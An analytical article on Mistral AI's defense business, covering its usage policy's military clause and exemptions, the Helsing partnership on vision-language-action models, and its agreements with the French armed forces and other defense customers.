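# Mistral AI's defense work: the Helsing partnership and the French armed forces

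## Mistral before the Helsing deal, and its rules on military use

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. It became known for releasing models that anyone can download. In February 2025 Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that develops AI for military use, and it later signed agreements with the French armed forces ministry. By May 2026 defense made up 10 to 15 percent of its revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).

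Whether this counts as a reversal depends on what the company had committed itself to beforehand. It had committed itself to fairly little.

### Open weights and early statements

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and a larger one, Mixtral 8x7B, that December. Both are open-weight models, meaning Mistral published their trained parameters, or "weights", so that other people can run and alter the models on their own machines. Mistral released both under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially, as long as they keep the required notices. The license contains no list of forbidden uses.

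Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules that 30 AI developers set for their users and also listed some models that came with no such rules, including Mixtral 8x7B. Meta, which also lets people download its models, put use restrictions in the license for Llama 2, including one on weapons-related content. Mistral chose not to do the same, so from 2023 onward any army could download its models and use them without asking.

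Mistral's openness has limits. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero on all twenty questions about training data, because Mistral keeps its datasets and some of its training code private, though a military user can manage without either. Not all of Mistral's downloadable models carry the Apache license. It released some of the larger ones for research and non-commercial use only, and the more recent Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified version of the MIT license, another permissive standard, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

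In 2023 and 2024 Mistral described itself as a champion of open models and a European alternative to the big American developers. It does not appear to have promised then to stay out of military work, or to have advertised for it. It looked civilian mostly because its visible products were a chat assistant and tools for programmers.

There were signs of interest in defense before the Helsing announcement. In late 2024 Mistral made a deal to refer potential customers with Faculty AI, a British company that works for government and defense clients. Sébastien Lecornu, then the French armed forces minister, had also already said that the army planned to use Mistral's software. Neither fact proves that soldiers were using Mistral's models at the time, since the deal was a sales channel and the minister was describing a plan. But the minister's remark suggests that Mistral's turn toward the military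 began before the Helsing partnership.

### What the usage policy bars

The closest thing to a civilian pledge is one line in Mistral's usage policy, which lists what people may not do with its hosted products, the services that run on Mistral's own platform, such as its chat assistant, Le Chat. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in effect from 28 November 2025, bars users from generating content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare", or the running of critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water. Mistral may suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

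Mistral placed the line under the heading "Illegal activities", in a passage that tells users to obey the law, forbids illegal activity, and then introduces a list with the words "For instance". The list also includes drug trafficking and human trafficking. If every item is an example of illegal activity, the line applies to an arms smuggler or a private militia, but not to an officer of a national army doing lawful work. Read without that context, it looks like a ban on all military content.

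The wording of the line, however, suggests that it covers lawful activities too. Running a power grid or a waterworks is legal, and Mistral would have had little reason to mention it if it meant to forbid only crimes. The French text, printed with the company's general terms in Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), is more direct. It gives "l'armée et la guerre" (the army and war) as examples of dangerous activities, without suggesting that only unlawful military activity counts.

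Borrowed wording is a likely explanation for the odd placement. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies had a category, separate from its ban on illegal activity, for activity with a "high risk of physical harm". The examples were weapons development, military and warfare, and the same three kinds of critical infrastructure. Klyman notes that many developers reuse other organizations' policies. If Mistral borrowed the wording and filed it under the nearest heading, the heading is weak evidence of what the company meant.

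On balance, the broad reading fits the words better, but it might still lose in court. Outside the United States, French law governs Mistral's general terms, and French contract law resolves doubts about a standard-form contract against the party that drafted it. A user accused of breaking the rule could argue that Mistral had labeled it a rule about illegal conduct. The policy contains no definition of "military" that would settle the matter.

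The same document also lists the principles behind Mistral's services. The first is "Be neutral", which Mistral explains by saying "we believe technology should be as neutral as possible". This is vague, and could refer to political slant in a chatbot's answers or to letting customers decide what the technology is for. Either way, it would be a strange first principle for a company that objected to military work on moral grounds, and it is more consistent with the hands-off position Mensch took in 2026.

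### One request, four sets of terms

For defense customers, an exemption near the top of the policy matters more than either reading of the ban. Mistral says the policy does not apply to products "deployed on a customer's infrastructure, on the infrastructure of our partners", or to its open-source models. So the same request can fall under different rules depending on where the model runs.

Suppose an army officer has a long reconnaissance report and wants a half-page summary.

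The officer could paste the report into Le Chat. The text then goes to Mistral's servers, and under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) any business customer using those servers must follow the usage policy, which Mistral may enforce through automated monitoring. A personal account would make no difference, since Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* also require users to comply with the policy. On the broad reading of the ban, the officer has broken it. On the narrow reading, summarizing a report is part of a lawful job and the officer has not. (The army's own security rules would probably forbid sending the report to an outside company in the first place.)

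If the ministry has installed a Mistral model on its own servers, which count as customer infrastructure, the usage policy does not apply. The published terms for this arrangement (Mistral AI, 2026), which took effect on 25 March 2026, contain no military clause. The ministry has to report security incidents and, if it pays by volume, how much it uses. Mistral may also audit the customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to premises and computers. The remedies in the audit clause are extra fees and the destruction of unauthorized copies, so its main purpose seems to be catching customers who use more than they paid for. The clause would not let Mistral continuously monitor what officers type.

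Customers who install Mistral's speech-generating models agree to comply with the usage policy, even on servers that the policy otherwise exempts. Mistral evidently had voice cloning and fraud in mind, since those are the misuses it lists. Read literally, though, the clause would also apply the military ban when an officer has a Mistral voice model read a summary aloud.

A ministry might also get the model through a cloud company or a reseller. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in effect from 28 May 2026, forbid uses that violate the law or "any of our policies". That phrase seems to include the usage policy, but the usage policy exempts partners' infrastructure, so it is unclear whether it applies. The terms' own list of restrictions does not mention military use. Mistral keeps the right to suspend access where continued use could cause harm to anyone, which is broad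 enough to cover many uses.

Finally, the officer's technical staff could download Mistral 7B and run it on a laptop. Only the Apache license would apply. The army would not need an account with Mistral or have to report its use to the company, and Mistral would have no way of knowing about the summary.

A newer model, Mistral Medium 3.5, might complicate this last case. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the model card, the document that describes the model to users, in *Prohibited Use Categories*. The quoted text bars "use in the development of weapons", and according to ConductAtlas this also applies to downloaded copies. That would conflict with the exemption for open models, and the quotation needs checking against the card itself. Even if the quotation is accurate, summarizing a reconnaissance report is not weapons development, and Klyman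 points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses do not generally refer to them.

These are Mistral's published terms, and a defense ministry is unlikely to rely on them alone. Mistral's general terms of February 2025 leave room for a separate written agreement. Such a contract could add limits, such as a ban on using the models to choose targets, or remove limits and allow military work on a hosted product. Klyman describes the result as an information gap, in which the developer and its client know what is permitted while regulators and the public may get the wrong idea. The document that sets out what the French army may do with Mistral's models is private, so the company's website doesn't answer that question.

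### When the ban appeared

Mistral had a rule on weapons before the Helsing deal, within about a year of the company's founding. Klyman, whose survey was last updated on 18 April 2024, found that Mistral was one of only seven developers that explicitly barred weapons-related content. The survey does not record whether Mistral's rules also mentioned the military.

Even then, the rules did not apply to everyone. For people who used Mistral AI's models through a cloud company, its *Terms of service*, in a copy stored in October 2024, replaced the ordinary terms of use and the terms for Le Chat with a general duty not to use the models for unlawful purposes or to harm third parties. The document does not mention weapons or the military. A ban on harming third parties would be awkward for an army that wanted help with an attack, but it reads like standard legal language and was probably not written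 with armies in mind.

The words "military and warfare" appear, in French, in Mistral's general terms of February 2025. The company's legal team signed that file on 8 February, two days before the Helsing announcement. The usage policy inside it is dated 6 February 2024, while all the other parts are dated 6 February 2025. The earlier date would make the military ban a year older, but it is probably a typing error. The policy names Le Chat, which Mistral only launched on 26 February 2024, and in April 2024 Klyman found the company's rules in its terms of use and in Le Chat's moderation policy, with no separate usage policy. One of those older documents could still have contained the military wording, and it is unknown when that wording first appeared.

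Mistral committed to a ban on military content and a partnership with a military AI company in the same week. The simplest explanation is that its lawyers saw no conflict, because the ban covered Mistral's own platform and the defense work would happen elsewhere. OpenAI had faced the same problem and deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Mistral instead kept its ban and specified where it does not apply.

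The French original of Mistral's February 2025 policy covers services "accessible on our platform" and does not explicitly exempt customers' servers or open models. The general terms defined Mistral's services more widely and required users of all of them to follow the policy, so a cautious ministry lawyer could have worried that it applied there too. By 28 November 2025, Mistral had made the exemption explicit. This is the only documented change to the rules that helps defense customers, and it mostly confirmed an arrangement that cloud customers already had.

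The military clause was still there on 10 May 2026, when ConductAtlas captured it, and the tracker's July copy still had the exemption. Mistral also added a clause against malware and hacking some time after November 2025. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) lists small changes for June 2026: a new product name, Vibe, in place of Le Chat, a new form for reporting violations, and looser wording on how quickly Mistral would respond. In September ConductAtlas found only new navigation links, and its last successful capture, on 21 October 2026, showed no newer version. The tracking is automated, so the evidence that the ban survived the summer is that the software detected no removal.

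## The partnership with Helsing

Helsing was making weapons as well as software by the time Mistral partnered with it. The German company started in 2021 and at first produced only battlefield software, according to Sraders in *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence* (2025). For the Eurofighter, a European combat jet, it works on electronic warfare, which includes detecting and jamming enemy radar. Shortly before the Mistral deal, Helsing announced that it would also build attack drones. Its HX-2 strike drone draws on technology it had developed for Ukraine, according to Cranny-Evans in *Helsing and Mistral announce vision-language-action AI partnership* (2025).

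The Helsing partnership was a bigger step for Mistral than its referral deal with Faculty AI, because Mistral agreed to develop military technology with a company whose strike drones were already in Ukraine.

### What the companies announced

The two companies announced the partnership on 10 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. According to Helsing's press release (2025), they would "jointly develop next-generation AI systems for the defence of Europe". The work would focus on vision-language-action models, which turn images and natural-language instructions into actions for a machine to carry out. The companies wanted "defence platforms" (the industry's term for equipment such as aircraft, vehicles and drones) to interpret their surroundings, communicate with operators in natural language and support faster decisions.

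Gundbert Scherf, a co-founder of Helsing, argued that Europe needs to assert itself as a geopolitical power and that leadership in AI is the key to its security and prosperity. Mensch also spoke of European technological leadership and strategic advantage. Only Antoine Bordes, then Helsing's vice president of AI, made an argument about military operations themselves. He said that robotics and AI would make them more efficient, reduce risks and speed up decisions in high-stakes situations. European leadership is a reason for two European companies to work together, but it has no bearing on whether this kind of model would work well in combat.

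Mensch also called Mistral's models "instrumental in developing a new generation of defence systems". This could be ordinary promotional language, or it could refer to work already under way. Cranny-Evans wrote the same day that Mistral had established defense customers but had disclosed little about its role. That fits the French minister's earlier remark about the army's plans.

The announcement was short, and it left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the project:

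- **Money.** The companies gave no contract value or investment, and did not say who would pay whom.
- **Weapons and vehicles.** They mentioned strike drones and the Eurofighter as examples of Helsing's experience, without saying that the joint models would go into either.
- **Dates.** They set no deadline for a prototype, a test or a delivery.
- **Human control.** They spoke of "human-AI collaboration on the battlefield", which implies that people would be involved somewhere, but not which decisions those people would have to make.

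Early coverage was mostly about business and geopolitics. The Next Web's *Europe boosts military AI as Mistral and Helsing form defence tech alliance* (2025) linked the deal to a boom in European defense technology, driven by fear of Russia and by Donald Trump's threats to NATO. Sraders pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a model reportedly comparable to ChatGPT but cheaper, which raised questions about how Mistral would compete. One answer would be to sell to governments that prefer a European supplier.

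Cranny-Evans, writing for a defense trade publication, focused more on the technology. People and machines on the battlefield need to communicate, and a model that connects images with language could help a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a piloted one, talk to the crew it supports. Cranny-Evans also compared the deal to OpenAI's 2024 partnership with Anduril, an American defense company, so Mistral was not the first large AI developer to partner with a defense company.

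The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, also lists the deal in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop AI-driven defence systems*, classifies the deal as an "AI Hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not done so. This is weak evidence of official concern, because an AI system generated both the summary and the reasoning, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its own views or those of its members. The summary also describes the partners as developing "autonomous drones", which goes beyond the joint work on models that they had announced.

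### How a vision-language-action model works

While a large language model takes in text and produces text, a vision-language-action model takes in both text and camera images and produces movements. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 183 pieces of research on these models and on drone control, and describes a typical three-part design.

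The first part, a visual encoder, converts each camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers representing pieces of the picture. The software also converts the instruction, such as "fly to the red building", into tokens. A spoken order could go through speech recognition first. A vision-language model then processes both sets of tokens together. Its training on a vast number of images and texts from the internet lets it connect the words "red building" with the right part of the picture. Finally, an action head converts the result into commands, such as joint movements for a robot arm or a series of positions for a drone.

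Sa and colleagues write this as a single formula:

$$a_t = f_{\text{act}}(f_{\text{VLM}}(f_{\text{vis}}(I_t), \text{Tok}(\ell), q_t))$$

Here *I* is the camera image at time *t*, *ℓ* is the instruction, *q* is the machine's state (such as the position of its joints), and *a* is the resulting action. The three functions are the encoder, the vision-language model and the action head, and Tok converts words into tokens.

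Large models are slow, and a flying machine needs constant small adjustments. Most current systems therefore produce a "chunk" of several future actions at once. The machine often carries out the whole chunk before the model processes a new image.

Developers usually train these systems on recordings of people doing the task. A small error can then put the machine in a situation the recordings didn't cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. Practice by trial and error, usually in simulation, can reduce the problem. Language is another limitation, and an awkward one for European armies. Sa and colleagues found that developers had trained and tested all current systems only in English.

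Some designs split the work between a large model that plans and a small one that handles movement. Mistral published a system like this in July 2026, described in *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). A model with 8 billion parameters receives an instruction and images from one ordinary camera, and picks the next point to move to every two seconds. A much smaller model turns that point into a detailed path, updated ten times a second, and a controller turns the path into 100 motor commands per second. In a standard simulated test, where a robot follows written directions through unfamiliar buildings, the system stopped within three meters of the goal 77.4 percent of the time, which was a record.

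### An example with a reconnaissance drone

The product below is a hypothetical example of how such a model could work in the field. Neither Mistral nor Helsing has described a product like it.

An operator tells a drone, "Follow the river to the second bridge and report any vehicles under the trees." The model combines the order with the camera image, and perhaps a map, and proposes a route. The operator sees the route on a screen and approves it before the drone moves.

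An operator cannot approve every movement of a drone in flight. At the speeds in Mistral's navigation system, the operator would have two seconds to consider each new point and a hundredth of a second for each motor command. Approval only makes sense for larger decisions, such as the route, a change of area or the use of a weapon.

Suppose the model counts a railway bridge that the operator had not meant to include, and the drone stops one bridge too early. The operator types, "That was a railway bridge, go on to the next one." The model receives the correction as a new instruction, which affects the next chunk of actions. Language is most useful here because the operator can fix the mistake without taking over the controls or reprogramming anything.

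For emergencies, a safer design would give the operator a separate switch that stops the drone by acting directly on the flight controls. Mistral's navigation model can issue a "stop" command, but it does so when it calculates that the task is complete, which doesn't help if the model itself is malfunctioning. Both the switch and the typed correction need a working radio link, so the designers would also have to decide in advance what the drone may do if an enemy jams the signal.

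At the correct bridge, the model produces a report of three trucks under the trees on the north bank, with pictures attached. The operator checks the pictures before passing the report on. This check is the last easy chance to catch an error, such as farm trailers misidentified as trucks.

So far the drone has only navigated and reported, but targeting would require very little change to the design. *UAV-Track VLA*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that steers a drone to follow a target, given an instruction in words about what the target looks like and how the drone should fly. The model outputs the target's relative position and the drone's next 25 movements, each a shift in three dimensions and a turn. The researchers tested tracking in simulation, without a weapon. But a drone that can keep a particular truck in view could film it, pass its position to artillery or, if it carried explosives,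 fly into it.

The phrase "vision-language-action model" therefore reveals little about what Mistral and Helsing meant to build. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. It differs from a reconnaissance aid mostly in what the machine carries and which steps need a person's approval. The companies disclosed neither, and Mistral's usage policy, with its exemptions, would not provide this information.

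Targeting may not have been the main attraction. Helsing had strike drones before the partnership, so it did not need Mistral's models to make one. Large models are also hard to run on small aircraft, which have little room for computers and need fast responses. Mistral's strength was language, and its most obvious contribution would be to let operators give orders and get explanations in ordinary words. That could still make a weapon more effective, even if another system guided it to the target.

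### What has come of it

No joint product, paper or test from the partnership is publicly known, and neither company is known to have ended it. On 24 April 2026, more than fourteen months after the partnership was announced, Mistral published a customer page about it, *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026). The page repeats the 2025 announcement almost point by point and adds no results. It suggests that Mistral still considered the partnership worth advertising, which is some evidence against a quiet breakup, though a company can easily leave old marketing material online.

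A month later, AFP reported that small Mistral models "could be" built into drones and other weapons systems. This wording suggests that no such system was yet known to be in service.

Mistral's navigation model of July 2026 is the closest thing it has published to the technology the partnership promised, but there is no sign that the model came out of the partnership. In its announcement, *Introducing Robostral Navigate*, Mistral called it the company's first model for robot navigation, "built entirely in-house", and suggested uses in manufacturing, delivery, logistics and hospitality. Mistral also said that the model runs on flying robots, but both machines in the technical paper drive on the ground. The system's path consists of movements across a flat surface plus turns, so a drone would need something else to control its height. Mistral had given no details on availability at launch,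 according to The Decoder's *Mistral enters robotics with Robostral Navigate*. The model shows that Mistral has some of the skills the partnership called for, but not that Helsing has used them.

Helsing has grown quickly. It raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion (Deutscher, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*, 2026), compared with about €5 billion when the partnership began. Germany was also preparing to give it a €580 million contract for software to connect forces in air combat (Stan, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*, 2026). A lack of money therefore probably doesn't explain the silence. Helsing could be continuing the joint work in secret, as defense companies often do, or it could now be able to build what it needs alone.

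Helsing has since become more specific about human control, though not in connection with Mistral. In June 2026 Bordes, by then Helsing's chief scientific officer, told students that AI should not make the decision to open fire and that engineers could design interfaces requiring several military experts to approve it. In the same talk, reported in École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our* (2026), Bordes predicted that pilots would have a lesser role and intervene only when necessary. These positions are compatible if flying and firing have different rules, but a person who rarely intervenes may find it harder to judge a critical situation.

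In November Helsing launched Clarity, a platform that searches drone, satellite and other data for military targets. An operator must review the evidence, select each target and authorize every transfer of information to a weapon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*. Clarity also records who made each decision. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, points out that these records make errors traceable but leave open how much responsibility falls on the operator. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force uses the platform, and Mistral has no known role in it. Still, Helsing and Mistral could have given similar details about the rules for their own project in 2025.

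Mistral's more concrete military robotics work is with the French state. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists the Pendragon robotic unit among the projects under Mistral's partnership with the armed forces ministry.

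## Agreements with the French armed forces, and the customers that followed

AMIAD, the agency in charge of Pendragon, also oversees Mistral's work for the French armed forces. The ministry set it up in May 2024, two months after launching an AI strategy, and its director answers directly to the minister. Before AMIAD existed, individual services had mostly started AI projects on their own. In *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a January 2025 press kit from the Ministère des Armées, the ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI, from ideas to tools already in service. AMIAD's job is to coordinate these projects and get the useful ones to the troops.

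AMIAD had just over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to have 300 by the end of 2026, most of them at a technical center in Bruz, near Rennes. The ministry also has a supercomputer for secret data at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris, so it can run large AI models without sending anything to a commercial data center.

The agency Mistral was dealing with develops weapons technology itself. In one project, software connected to a 20 mm cannon predicts where a small drone will be and proposes where to aim. In another, software searches the video from an armored vehicle's sights for enemy vehicles and alerts the crew. Mistral has no known role in either project.

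### The protocol of March 2025

The January press kit mentions a recent "rapprochement" with Mistral as an example of AMIAD's work with companies. It also refers to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris as a future event. Mistral and the ministry were therefore building a relationship before Mistral announced the Helsing partnership at that summit.

AMIAD and Mistral signed a cooperation protocol on 4 March 2025, when Lecornu, the armed forces minister, opened AMIAD's research center in Palaiseau, south of Paris. Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of AMIAD, and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, were the signatories. The ministry's press release, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2025), calls this the beginning of a strategic relationship and refers to a "future partnership". The protocol therefore seems to be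 more a statement of intent than an order for software.

The protocol's two parts are joint research and "industrialization", which means turning some of the technology into finished products for the French forces. The research covers multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation and embedded models. An embedded model runs on a computer inside equipment such as a vehicle or a drone, so it has to be small, but it can work without a connection to a data center.

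Mistral thus agreed at the outset to work on research that could end up in military equipment. At the same event, Lecornu launched an AMIAD program for autonomous robots that operate as a pack, although the ministry did not say that Mistral would take part.

Little is public about the research's results. Mistral's customer page, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026), lists the protocol's topics almost word for word but no finished product.

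### The framework agreement

The second agreement was a three-year framework agreement, a purchasing contract that sets the terms on which a public body may place orders. The ministry formally notified Mistral of it on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry did not disclose the price. The agreement lets the forces order Mistral's products but doesn't show how many of them have done so, so Army Recognition's headline overstates what is known.

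The armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies attached to it can all use Mistral's models, software and services under the agreement, according to Marchandon in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The public bodies include the atomic energy commission (CEA), which works on France's nuclear weapons as well as civilian research, the aerospace research office ONERA, and the naval hydrographic service, which charts the seas. AMIAD oversees the arrangement.

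Mistral promised to install its products "on France's own infrastructure". What soldiers type should then stay on computers the French state controls, and the models could keep running if a foreign government cut off access to a cloud service. The ministry would still need Mistral for new versions. Mistral's usage policy does not cover this work, because it exempts customer infrastructure.

Mistral also said it would fine-tune models on defense data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's data to fit it to particular tasks. For example, engineers could collect several thousand field reports, each paired with a good summary by an experienced officer, and train the model to write similar summaries. The model would also learn abbreviations, report formats and equipment names that rarely appear on the public internet.

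Fine-tuning a model on secret reports creates a security problem, because language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them later. The model would have to stay as secret as the reports, and Mistral could not reuse it in a commercial product. If Mistral's own engineers do the fine-tuning, some may also need security clearances.

Other armed forces have also adopted language models, but RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that France stands out for preferring a domestic supplier to foreign ones.

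### What the forces use the models for

The ministry divides its AI into three kinds. Administrative AI helps with tasks such as personnel and finance. Operational AI helps commanders and analysts understand a situation and plan. Embedded AI runs inside equipment, often in real time. Rondepierre pointed out that putting AI in a missile's guidance system or a fighter jet differs from running it in a data center. There is more public evidence of Mistral's work on administrative AI than on operational AI, and the least on embedded AI.

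In October 2026 Thierry, who had interviewed AMIAD's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, listed drafting arms contracts among the partnership's purposes, the most specific office task linked to Mistral so far. Army Recognition suggested many others, including translating technical manuals, preparing briefings and making scanned field reports searchable. These are plausible, but the outlet inferred them from Mistral's product range and the scope of the agreement, so they are not evidence of how soldiers use Mistral's models.

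The French Army also has a language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff, according to Ruitenberg (2026) in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*. The army developed the model itself, but because training a large model from scratch is very expensive, it may have started from an existing open-weight model. That could have been one of Mistral's, though no link is confirmed.

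**Analysis for headquarters.** Thierry also mentioned planning naval missions. Mensch told AFP that Mistral's platform was "very useful in a military headquarters" and for coordinating units on the battlefield. The platform uses AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

Suppose a headquarters has to move a tank company by morning, and an officer asks an agent which bridges on the route can carry the tanks. The agent would look up the bridges in the army engineers' database, search recent drone reports for damage, compare each bridge's load limit with the weight of a tank, and draft an answer with links to its sources. A person could do the same in an hour or two. The danger is that the agent misses a report and the officer, who is short of time, doesn't check.

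Like the reconnaissance drone, the agent would need very little change to be used for targeting. It could list every enemy gun reported in the past hour within range of French artillery.

AFP reported that small Mistral models "could" go into weapons, but no French weapon or drone in service is publicly known to contain one.

The nearest thing to a real case is Pendragon, a planned combat unit in which AI coordinates several drones and ground robots and helps them navigate, while only humans decide to fire, according to press reports summarized in OECD's *French Army Develops Autonomous AI Combat Robots, Raising Future Risks* (2025). The summary of Thierry's article uses the French verb "piloter" for what Mistral's technology does for the unit, which can mean either steering the robots or directing the unit. In the second case, Mistral's models might turn a commander's order into a task for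 each robot and leave the driving to other software. Either way, the technology would have a combat role that goes well beyond paperwork.

### Arcadia

Mistral is also helping to develop Arcadia, a command system for the French forces, with companies including Thales, Airbus and Safran's AI business. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, called Arcadia France's answer to Maven. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps commanders find targets. NATO uses it, and Justel questioned whether France should adopt it "blindly".

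By June 2026 the army had tried Arcadia in two exercises, one in Romania and one in France. It planned another test with allies that month in a NATO exercise, which Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026) also reported. Arcadia is still in development. The ministry showed it to the press on 29 September, and it will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (2026). Mistral's three-year framework agreement would then have about a year left.

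It is not publicly known which parts of Arcadia come from Mistral. Mistral's models would be an obvious choice for summarizing reports or answering officers' questions, and other partners have more experience with radar and satellite images. But *France prepares Ukraine-inspired 'kill web' for battlefield awareness* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported that Arcadia will also include a "kill web", a network that connects many sensors with many weapons, so that a drone from one unit can find a target for another unit's artillery. Even if Mistral supplied only the part that handles text, that part's output could feed into decisions about what to hit.

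In October 2026, France failed to win European funding for Arcadia. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that the shortlisted projects each brought together around ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia was, for the time being, "too typically French". The French original, *IA militaire* (2026), has "trop franco-français", which is closer to "too exclusively French". The objection was evidently to the choice of partners, so France might do better with a more international team.

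The project could continue without EU money. A week after the loss, the chief of the French defense staff argued that control of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not leave it to China or the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). A national system protects France from depending on Washington, but it gives other Europeans little reason to pay for it.

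### Faster purchases

On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, who had succeeded Lecornu as armed forces minister, declared defense AI an "essential security interest" of France. She said this put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

In practice, the decision affects procurement. Under EU law, public bodies normally have to advertise large contracts and let companies from across the Union compete for them. The EU treaties allow exceptions for a state's essential security interests, and the ministry wants to use exceptional purchasing procedures of this kind. Vautrin said that, where necessary, purchases that used to take months would take weeks. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision.

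It is unclear how much the designation covers. The ministry's press release, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026), defines defense AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Software that steers a combat robot fits that definition, but a tool for drafting contracts does not seem to. Analysis for headquarters could fall on either side, although Vautrin's examples included intelligence and the conduct of operations. EU courts also interpret the security exception narrowly, so a minister's declaration does not guarantee that every contract will qualify.

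Vautrin wanted the decision to bring in new suppliers faster, especially AI start-ups, some of which could become Mistral's competitors. It is not a special favor to Mistral, which already had its framework agreement. Mistral may benefit more in equipment, if the ministry can buy AI for weapons systems more quickly.

Another obstacle is that arms manufacturers often build closed systems, which makes it hard to add another company's software. In November 2026 the DGA, the French arms procurement agency, was revising its contract clauses to require open designs that can accept AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). If the DGA succeeds, the ministry could put a Mistral model into a vehicle without the manufacturer's agreement.

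### Customers outside the French ministry

Luxembourg, an early foreign defense customer, signed a partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025, six months before the French framework agreement. Most of the partnership concerned public services, research and a new Mistral office in the country, but the defense minister also signed a contract to bring AI tools into the armed forces' work. As in France, the products would run on site so that sensitive data stayed under the state's control, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025).

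Luxembourg's government, which buys Mistral's products for its soldiers, later became a shareholder too. Lunden (2026) reported in *France's Mistral raises €3B for AI with an accent on sovereignty* that Luxembourg joined the €3 billion funding round Mistral announced in September 2026, which valued the company at more than €21 billion.

By May 2026 Mistral also had an active contract with Singapore's armed forces, according to AFP, which gave no details of the work. Singapore may want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers and a model it can run on its own computers, since it has no stake in European independence as such. Lunden also mentioned relationships with the governments of Germany, England and the Netherlands, but these are not necessarily military.

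On 28 May 2026 Mistral announced a five-year partnership with the European aircraft manufacturer Airbus, covering civilian work as well as Airbus's defense business. Airbus makes military transport planes, helicopters and satellites, and helps build the Eurofighter. The deal could give Mistral a way into equipment that armies buy from other companies, but it does not necessarily mean that Mistral's models will be used in fighter jets. In November the two companies extended their cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

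*Mistral AI avance ses pions à Kiev pour bâtir une alternative européenne* (Intelligence Online, June 2026) reported that Mistral would send a team to Kyiv, with support from the French defense mission, to work with Ukraine's center for defense technology innovation. The aim was to gain access to Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, and its combat data. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared picture of the front.

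This data would be valuable because France has little of its own from a war of this kind. In exercises, reports are tidy and the enemy is predictable, while Delta contains years of incomplete, contradictory information about an opponent who is trying to hide. A model fine-tuned or tested on it might perform better in real fighting. But the report described a plan and does not establish that Mistral received the data.

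Lunden wrote that Mensch had projected Mistral's total revenue would pass $1 billion in 2026. If it does and defense keeps the 10 to 15 percent share that AFP reported in May, defense work would bring in roughly $100 million to $150 million or more.

This rough estimate covers all of Mistral's defense work, not just the French contract, and how the company counts mixed deals such as the one with Airbus is unknown. The French ministry's AI strategy had a budget of €130 million in 2024, which was due to double by the end of the current military spending plan, according to Army Recognition. That money also has to pay for other projects. Either Mistral's other defense customers contribute a good part of Mistral's defense total, or its French orders already take up a large share of what the ministry spends on AI.

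## Mistral's reasons, the objections, and who sets the limits

In February 2025 Mistral justified its defense work mostly by citing European leadership. Mensch made a fuller case in May 2026. On 12 May he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). On 28 May he took reporters' questions at Mistral's first AI conference, in Paris.

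### Adversaries and the Pope

Mensch's most basic argument is that Europe's adversaries already use military AI, so Europe needs its own. He told the inquiry that the Russian army uses AI in drones on a massive scale. He argued that Europe's conventional forces will not deter an attack without AI-driven defenses against those drones. He extended the argument beyond headquarters software to autonomous systems, where he called AI indispensable.

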